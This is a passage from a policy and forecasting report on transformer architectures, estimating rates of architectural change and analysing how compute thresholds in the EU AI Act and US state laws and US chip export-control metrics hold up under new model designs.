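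Both numbers come from small, fairly inactive groups. Manifold uses play money, and only three new traders joined the market while its price rose from 56 to 64 percent. The Metaculus figure rose from 72 percent with 13 forecasters in October 2024 to 98 percent with 20. It probably deserves more weight because it is newer, but 20 people can't reliably distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 6 percent one.

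Forecasts in other markets depend heavily on definitions. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* reached 97 percent under a very loose definition, which counted the best model as transformer-based unless it differed from the transformer as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks.

Two markets about the end of 2027 are hard to reconcile. Traders on Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gave only a 15 percent chance of a loss, and a shift to hybrids wouldn't count as one. Traders on Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave a 63 percent chance that the best model would be "transformer-like", even though the rules allow recurrent layers, approximate attention and many other changes. A different architecture could produce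 the best model without becoming dominant across the field, which may explain part of the difference. But the markets had six and ten traders, so one confident person could have set either price. The second market's definition also requires a positional encoding, which may exclude Kimi K3 because it has no separate one.

Forecasts become less confident over longer periods. The Manifold market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44 percent. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A model qualifies as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. K3 would therefore count, but a model built mostly from Mamba-2 layers might not, even though Mamba-2 is mathematically close to linear attention.

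### What researchers and executives expect

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of students in early 2026 that he would bet on another architecture bringing as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling has failed, but he has argued that for years and has a reputation at stake. Altman gave no date and did not say that OpenAI had found such a design. He may expect the next architecture to add to progress that transformers are still making. He also has a commercial reason to promise breakthroughs, since OpenAI depends on investors who expect them.

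OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more confident about the present approach. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had settled how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." He said OpenAI was backing one line of models because computing power is scarce. It had stopped offering video generation, partly because that used a different kind of model, and kept image generation, which it had built on its GPT architecture. OpenAI is still looking for alternatives, though. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, to work on new architectures, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*.

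Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, thinks the field has stopped exploring. He argues that investors' demands and the fear that rivals will publish first push researchers toward small, safe improvements, according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*. Before 2017, researchers spent years making minor improvements to recurrent networks, and the transformer made most of that work irrelevant. Jones fears they are now repeating the mistake. He co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that promotes its search for new designs, so he benefits if people believe him. But he told a finance audience in March 2026 that he isn't "anti-Transformer" and still sees enormous value in the design, according to MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026).

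Jones's technical complaint is that transformers learn inefficiently. A 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data that a self-driving car needs, and can then drive in another country. Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author of the paper, who later worked at OpenAI, has a similar doubt. In *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of the podcast Effron presents, he was enthusiastic about coding agents but unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. But in May 2026 Kaiser argued for the transformer in a public debate against Jones and researchers from Pathway and Liquid AI, two companies that sell alternatives (Pathway, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers*, 2026).

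These statements are better evidence that a new design would be useful than that anyone will find one soon. None of these people gave a probability or a deadline, and nearly all of them have a financial interest in one answer. Their companies' actions are more informative. OpenAI has put most of its resources into the GPT line and a smaller amount into looking for a successor, which suggests that it considers a replacement possible but not imminent.

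### Estimates for the four kinds of change

No forecaster has published separate figures for component, mixer, depth and full-replacement changes. The rates below are this report's own estimates, based on judgment rather than a statistical model. There are too few historical cases to calculate a base rate.

In each case the event is that a change becomes usual, meaning that more than half of the strongest models with published designs have it. Every leading model already contains component changes, so for those the event is that one more becomes usual. If *h* is the chance of the event in any one year, the chance that it still hasn't happened after *n* years is:

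$$(1-h)^n$$

If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it hasn't happened after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so it has a 41 percent chance of happening by then.

**The chance that another component change becomes common is 70 percent a year.** Between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024, at least four component changes became common, including rotary position encoding and mixtures of experts. That pace implies roughly an even chance of another in any given year. The current chance looks higher because several candidates are already spreading. K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3 use sparse attention, and Raschka notes that K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra share a method for compressing the vectors that experts process. The estimate is no higher mainly because laboratories may adopt different changes, so no single one reaches half of the models.

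**The estimated chance of a mixer change is 40 percent a year.** Five of the eleven open-weight models on the September 2026 list by Tan and colleagues are hybrids with linear attention, so one more would make a majority. Kernels and serving software now exist for KDA, Moonshot's linear attention method, which makes it easier for others to adopt. But DeepSeek and MiniMax save computation in ways that keep attention in every layer, and MiniMax chose this after trying linear attention. Development is also slow. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Moonshot reportedly began designing KDA in January 2025 and took about a year and a half to bring it to full scale.

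**Depth change, 12 percent a year.** OpenAI's reported use of looping in Astra could encourage others. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, warning that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Kahn also mentions a commercial motive, since hidden reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train on a model's output. Small developers have already adopted the method. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs the same 22 layers twice, which Raschka considers a modest change that roughly doubles the model's effective size.

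The case against a rapid spread is mostly about computing power. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less of it, but in controlled comparisons by Schwethelm and colleagues, looped models needed more arithmetic for the same quality, though fewer parameters. Larger looped models have also used fewer passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) lists 32 for Huginn, four for Ouro and two for Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. The essay relies on an AI model's summary of the literature, although the first two figures match the original papers. Safety concerns could also slow adoption, and OpenAI says it limits looping for that reason.

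A loop that runs twice matters much less than one that runs fifty times. The chance that hidden depth at least ten times GPT-4's becomes usual among leading models is lower, at perhaps 4 percent a year, or about 18 percent over five years. The change could happen suddenly, because Huginn's results suggest that a developer could train with few passes through the loop and then raise the number with little extra training.

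The transformer has an estimated 2 percent chance per year of being fully replaced. It overtook the LSTM within about three years, so a replacement can spread quickly once it works. Several of the transformer's inventors are now looking for one, and large sums are going into the search. But no leading model with a published design comes close to being a full replacement, and a new kind of network would also need new software and perhaps new chips. Mathematicians have also proved, under a standard assumption, that on some tasks any method of combining information across a long text must fall short if it uses less computation than attention. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes this as the strongest argument for hybrids over clean replacements.

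| Kind of change | Annual chance | Within two years | Within five years | Plausible annual range | Five-year chance across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component change | 70% | 91% | Over 99% | 50 to 90% | 97% to over 99% |
| Mixer change | 40% | 64% | 92% | 20 to 60% | 67 to 99% |
| Depth change | 12% | 23% | 47% | 5 to 25% | 23 to 76% |
| Full replacement | 2% | 4% | 10% | 1 to 5% | 5 to 23% |

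The depth estimate is the least certain, because a single disclosure about Astra could change it substantially. An estimate of 25 percent a year would be more reasonable than 12 if OpenAI showed that looping explained most of Astra's improvement, and 5 percent would be more reasonable if it showed that looping had mattered little.

The formula also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is doubtful for full replacement. KDA took a year and a half to reach a leading model even though it fits into an ordinary transformer block, so a new kind of network that becomes standard by the end of 2028 probably already exists in some form. If the yearly chance is 1 percent for the first two years and 3 percent afterwards, the two-year chance halves to 2 percent, while the five-year chance barely changes, at 11 percent.

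Whether the transformer stays dominant then depends mainly on the definition. A middle definition, on which a transformer must keep attention in at least some layers, needs one more estimate. Leading models could drop attention altogether and keep the rest of the block, which seems about as hard as Moonshot's caution with K3's last 24 attention layers suggests. At 3 percent a year for that, and treating it as independent of full replacement, the chances are:

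| What counts as a transformer | Still the usual design after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is the mixer in every layer | 36% | 8% |
| Attention is the mixer in at least some layers | 90% | 78% |
| Any stack of token-processing blocks | 96% | 90% |

### If AI systems search for the next architecture

All these rates could rise if AI systems take over the search for better designs. Dubach gives two examples. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, sped up a kernel used for Gemini by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AutoResearch, a short program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets an agent change a model's training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep the changes that help. It found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11 percent.

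Both systems improved an existing design, so they are stronger evidence for faster changes to components than for a replacement of the transformer. Five-minute experiments are also likely to miss designs whose advantage appears only at scale. A Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer sold the position because they expected researchers to neglect architecture and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

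If AI nevertheless doubled the pace of every step, in line with METR's estimate of recent progress at Anthropic, five years would bring ten years' worth of change. The chance of full replacement within five years would rise from 10 to 18 percent, the chance that looping or another depth change becomes usual would rise from 47 to 72 percent, and the chance that leading models still use some attention would fall from 78 to 60 percent. Doubling probably overstates the speedup for full replacement, because large training runs and chip factories would still take time. It would be evidence for the faster rate if an AI system invented a mixer that still beat attention in a training run as large as those in *Kimi Linear*. None of the searches Dubach describes has done this.

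## Rules triggered by training compute

Several laws place extra duties on AI developers once a model's training exceeds a set number of FLOP. A FLOP count works for any kind of network, so a change of architecture doesn't make these laws unworkable. But it can change how capable a model is for a given count, and lawmakers based these thresholds on the models of 2023.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold for its strictest duties. Article 51, in the July 27, 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts the model on the EU market, called the provider, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since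 August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order its provider to withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (European Commission (2026)).

The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider and don't accept the argument that its safety measures have already dealt with the risk.

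California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the threshold have lighter duties, including reporting safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

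New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). One amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

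| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | The legislature |

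There is no federal compute threshold alongside the state laws. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the White House later revoked it, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists no federal successor. The White House also issued an order aimed at curbing state AI laws shortly before New York enacted its own (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York signed amendments to its law three months later. Congress could still override both states' laws.

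### Counting FLOP for any design

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider estimates a model's total training compute before the main training run starts and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The provider can use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could actually use 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

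The simplest method looks only at the hardware:

$$C=N\cdot L\cdot H\cdot U$$

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of each chip, and *U* is the average share of that speed they reach. About 2,600 H100 GPUs running at half their peak speed for 90 days would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 26,000 would reach 10²⁶. The formula doesn't depend on the architecture, so it works equally well for a transformer, a hybrid or a text diffusion model. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas the export-control measure of a chip multiplies its speed by the bit length of the numbers.

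The guidelines' other method does depend on the design. For large transformers that use all their parameters on every token, providers may use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token. The same rule gives the wrong answer for many newer models, as these two hypothetical training runs show:

| Model | Rule applied to all parameters | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, 15 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
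| Looped transformer, 20 billion parameters run four times, 30 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

In both cases the error puts the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. A careful provider would avoid the error, because the guidelines limit the rule to dense transformers and offer a general version that counts the operations in each pass. But an outsider would need to know how many experts are active or how many times the layers repeat, and the leading closed laboratories don't publish this.

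No regulator can yet verify training compute figures independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes rely on what developers report. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest comparing the hardware-based estimate with one based on the model's parameters, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. The comparison works only if the regulator knows the architecture, so it gets harder as designs diverge from the standard transformer.

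Regulators also have to decide which computation counts. The EU total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer throws away. It leaves out failed experiments, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

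The distillation rule leaves a gap. A company could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent model it never releases, then 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model to reproduce much of the parent's capability. Only the smaller figure would count toward the released model's total. New York's original text closed part of this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, as Skadden notes. The 2026 amendment, whose text the New York State Senate has published, repealed and replaced that article.

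### When the same capability takes less compute

The count says little about risk unless a given number of FLOP buys roughly the same capability from year to year, and it doesn't. Suppose every generation brings the same overall gain that Moonshot estimates for Kimi K3 over K2, about 2.5-fold, and take a capability that first required slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Generation | FLOP needed for the same capability | Above the state thresholds (10²⁶)? | Above the EU threshold (10²⁵)? |
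|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slightly more than 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Third | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

One generation lowers the compute needed for the capability below the thresholds in both state laws, and three lower it below the EU threshold. K2 and K3 came out about a year apart, and other estimates of the pace of this decline are higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, the compute needed would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years, and at 60-fold in less than seven months.

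The calculation assumes the same gain at every scale, but the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. If the gain shrank from 2.5-fold to 2-fold and then 1.5-fold as the runs got smaller, the fourth generation would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still above the EU threshold. Gains that grow with scale also favor the developers with the most compute, whom these laws already cover.

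A new architecture could still cause a sudden drop in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Steady gains of 2.5-fold a year leave time for an annual review, but a full replacement with a 30-fold advantage would cut a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in one step. The developer would have no duty to notify anyone on the basis of compute, so regulators might hear of the model only after release. Full replacement is unlikely in any one year, but it is the change for which a fixed compute threshold works worst.

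People who call the EU threshold outdated often disagree about whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a reason to raise it, with a median forecast that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* argues instead that governments must lower their thresholds if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

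Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The EU's presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A model that reaches the frontier of three years ago with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP may not need the EU's strictest duties. But if that model can give practical help with making a biological weapon, the capability is as dangerous as before, and more people can afford to reproduce it. The argument for lowering the threshold is therefore stronger for laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's.

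### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a model by using more compute each time it answers, for example to write a longer chain of thought or to produce many answers and choose among them. This doesn't add to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of o3, which OpenAI demonstrated with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, uses.

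Ansari illustrates the effect with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use much more compute on each answer. That hypothetical hundredfold reduction would equal about five generations of 2.5-fold gains. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cautions that many techniques for using more compute on answers reach a plateau, after which more compute adds nothing.

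The mathematics score of Huginn, a looped transformer, depended on how many passes it made through its loop, although its training compute was the same each time. If large looped models behave this way, a model's capabilities could vary widely with the number of passes, which the operator chooses after release, while its training compute stays the same.

Regulators could respond by adding the compute used after training to the total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud companies track large amounts of it, and notes that this would be more intrusive because they would have to learn what customers were computing. The total would also rise with a model's popularity. A model that uses 74 billion FLOP per token and writes a trillion tokens a day would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 135 days, even if it only answered simple questions. A limit on the compute behind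 a single answer would be more relevant, but nobody could enforce it on an open-weight model running on private machines.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds usually accept that compute is an imperfect measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and developers can quantify it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluations. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

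Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that capability also depends on how people use a model after training. Looped transformers fit the argument, since the small ones Schwethelm and colleagues trained predicted text less well than ordinary models trained with the same compute.

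Later work has mostly combined the two positions. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as a practical tool but also want capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing threshold levels regularly, with advice from expert groups.

Hooker's criticism weakens the claim that models below the threshold are safe much more than the claim that models above it deserve a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has grown about fourfold a year. While that continues, the largest laboratories' best models will stay above 10²⁶ FLOP even if they adopt linear attention or another design that is 2.5 times as efficient. Equally capable models that fall below the threshold will come from developers who reach that capability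 later and with less compute.

A compute threshold can misclassify many models and still be useful if regulators can correct the mistakes. In the EU, providers can contest the presumption that applies above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's law has a weaker remedy because the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature once a year. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays outside that law, however capable it is, until the legislature changes the definition.

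### Alternatives to a fixed number

| Trigger | Depends on architecture? | Available before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Yes, through capability per FLOP | Yes | Misses capable models that were cheap to train |
| Developer's revenue | No | Yes | Misses capable companies with few sales |
| Capability tests | No | Only as a forecast | Depends on good tests and on how much compute the model may use |
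| Distance from the frontier | No | Only as a forecast | Drops dangerous models once the frontier moves on |
| Number of users | No | No | Misses dangerous models with few users |

The heavier duties in California and New York still depend on training compute, because they apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and compute thresholds. A company with billions in revenue whose largest model was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP has none of those duties. A revenue test would work independently of architecture only if meeting it were enough to trigger the duties.

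Capability tests are the most direct measure. The EU Act already allows the Commission to classify models using benchmarks and other technical tools, but the guidelines left the details to later legislation. A regulator would also have to decide which of the many models below the compute line to test, and how many passes or how long a chain of thought to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold relative to the frontier to decide which developers to audit, but acknowledges that such thresholds have their own problems. A threshold relative to the frontier would follow progress from any architecture, but a model could fall out of scope without becoming safer.

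A study for the Commission proposed the number of users as another indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This indicator suits harms that grow with use, such as errors or manipulation affecting millions of people, but it is a poor guide to the risk that one malicious group misuses a model.

Ansari suggests governing models in use as well as in training, and examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict them. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of these methods. But Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. A second rater checked only seven of the 20 ratings.

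Regularly updating the threshold is the smallest change to the present system, and the EU hasn't yet managed it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 still had the original number in July. Updating would work better if regulators knew which designs were becoming more efficient. The guidelines strongly advise providers to describe their architecture when they contest a classification, but a routine notification centers on the compute estimate and how the provider reached it. If the Commission asked for the architecture and benchmark results in every notification, it could measure capability per FLOP for each kind of design and see a sudden jump among models above the threshold. It would need its own tests to find such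 a jump among models below it.

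## Export controls and checks built into chips

Export controls restrict who can buy chips, so they take effect earlier than compute thresholds, which apply when a developer trains a model. US rules rate a chip mainly by its arithmetic speed, which is a good guide to its value for training but a poor one for some kinds of inference. How poor a guide it is depends on the model's architecture. Lawmakers and researchers also want ways to check where controlled chips are and what they are doing, and some of these checks rely heavily on assumptions about the models.

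### How the rules rate a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times M\times b$$

*M* is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers. Each operation counts as two FLOP, so TPP is the peak speed in trillions of FLOP per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest TPP counts. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs the controls, adopted TPP after exporters complained that the previous measure counted "operations" without defining them.

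Nvidia's Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. The older H200, which Nvidia can now sell to China under licence, peaks at 989.5 trillion, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's guide to the rules. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It brings small but efficient chips under the rules. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 3 if it measures 800 square millimetres and 6 if it measures 400. The smaller chip falls into the upper of two control categories, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set them out:

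| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A separate category covers memory chips that transfer more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre, but not memory already packaged with a processor.

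The original 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and a 2023 revision restricted those chips too. DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower connections with better software. Limiting one property of a chip is less effective when developers can redesign the workload around that limit.

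### The rules in force in December 2026

Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed some exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China at half of what US customers have received, and requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from every shipment. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule doesn't limit either. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second, while Blackwell exceeds both limits.

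A rule in force since November 19 covers remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 300 Blackwell GPUs or 758 H200s, and linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered customers. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system.

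Congress may soon tighten the controls through the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The House's final version of the annual defence bill on December 9 included the Act and two other export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the H200 is a generation older than the chips the Act targets.

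Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such controls work for long. Britain's restrictions on textile machinery failed to keep the technology from rivals, and limits on chips give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. But they also report that Huawei's production capacity was only 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would probably fall to 2.2 percent by 2027. The controls could therefore matter for several years even if they eventually fail.

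### Why a lower rating can cost little

Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has 3.54 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export. These ratios overstate the B300's advantage in inference, which memory often limits. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold.

The table repeats the earlier roofline calculation for Llama 3 70B. The third chip is a hypothetical H200 with its memory unchanged but its arithmetic speed cut to the H20's rating of about 148 trillion FLOP per second.

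| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Read a 2,048-token prompt | Write one token for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 8 TB/s | 115 ms | 17.6 ms |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 290 ms | 29.3 ms |
| H200 with the H20's arithmetic | 2,370 | 4.8 TB/s | 1,940 ms | 29.3 ms |

The cut-down chip has 6 percent of Blackwell's TPP but generates text 60 percent as fast, matching a full H200. It is much worse at processing prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed also limits text generation once about 36 users with short conversations share the chip.

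TPP suits the original aim of the controls because training, like reading a prompt, is mostly limited by arithmetic. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the controls are based on the assumption that larger training runs are the main source of new capability. That assumption has weakened as reasoning models use more compute to write long answers.

The January limit on memory bandwidth partly fixes this, but it is loose. A chip just under the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second could generate tokens for one user at about 81 percent of Blackwell's speed. The November threshold does not include memory. It takes 758 H200s or 300 Blackwells to reach 12 million TPP, and the H200s have about 50 percent more total memory bandwidth, so they could generate more tokens.

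The mismatch will probably grow. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double.

### Which chip property matters for each design

Attention with a long KV cache depends on memory bandwidth and capacity. If many users each have a 100,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, the chip must read about 33 gigabytes of a user's cache and do about 400 billion FLOP for each new token. Linear attention replaces the cache with a state of fixed size. If the same model used KDA, the mixer in Kimi K3, in every layer, the state would take up about 0.34 gigabytes per user. For each token, the chip would read the state, write it back, and do about 140 billion FLOP.

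Once enough users share the cost of fetching the parameters, each additional user adds this much time per token:

| Chip | Full attention, 100,000 tokens | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 4.1 ms | 0.08 ms |
| H200 | 6.8 ms | 0.14 ms |
| H200 with the H20's arithmetic | 6.8 ms | 0.95 ms |

With full attention, the cut-down chip again matches the H200. With linear attention, it is about seven times slower than the H200 because arithmetic speed is the limit. A move to linear attention would therefore make TPP a better measure of a chip's value for serving long conversations. It would also make weak chips more useful in absolute terms, since the cut-down chip runs linear attention about seven times faster than the H200 runs full attention. Current hybrids fall between the two columns because their remaining attention layers still keep a cache.

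**Looped layers** reduce the need for memory capacity but usually not for memory bandwidth, so a looped model can fit on a chip with less memory but usually won't run faster there. TPP becomes a fairer guide to speed only if the repeated layers fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. A limit on interconnect bandwidth would slow the training of looped models less, because they have fewer parameters to synchronise between GPUs.

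TPP has another weakness, which applies to any architecture. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model such as Kimi K3 works nearly as well with 4-bit parameters, a chip that specialises in low precision could do up to four times as many useful operations as another chip with the same TPP.

**Hard-wired chips** such as those from Taalas could be rated too low for running their built-in model and too high for other uses. Suppose a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into its transistors writes 10,000 tokens per second for one user. That takes about 160 trillion FLOP per second, so with 4-bit parameters its TPP would be 640, below every threshold in the control list. An H200 with the same 4-bit parameters could write about 1,200 tokens per second for one user, although it could serve far more users at once. The memory limit, which counts only traffic to separate memory chips,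 would also miss the hard-wired chip. But the hard-wired chip can't train a model or run a different one, so its computing power is worth much less to a buyer who wants to do either. A licensing officer would learn more from which model the chip contains than from its TPP.

**Analogue and probabilistic chips** don't fit the formula. An analogue chip multiplies with physical quantities such as electric currents, which have no fixed bit length. Its TPP would be twice as high if a regulator treated its results as 8-bit numbers rather than 4-bit ones. Extropic's planned Z1 uses random bit flips in place of many of the usual multiplications, so it is unclear what *M* would count. This matters little for now, because neither kind of chip runs leading models.

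### Checks on chips after sale

Export controls assume that someone can confirm who is using a chip, notice if it moves to a third country and stop restricted users from renting equivalent power. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The proposed checks differ in how much a regulator must know about the workload:

| Check | What it assumes about the workload | Status in December 2026 |
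|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of specifications | Nothing | Required for case-by-case exports to China |
| Location verification | Nothing | In the House's defence bill |
| Usage metering | Which resource reflects useful work | The November rule relies on exporters' knowledge instead |
| Matching power use to recorded work | What permitted work looks like | Tested on one GPU |
| Classifying work as training or inference | What both kinds of work look like | Tested on several GPU types |
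| Restricting data flow between chips | The order in which inference uses the layers | Proposed |

### Location verification

Location checks have the widest support among the proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven of them. Only three include export controls on AI chips.

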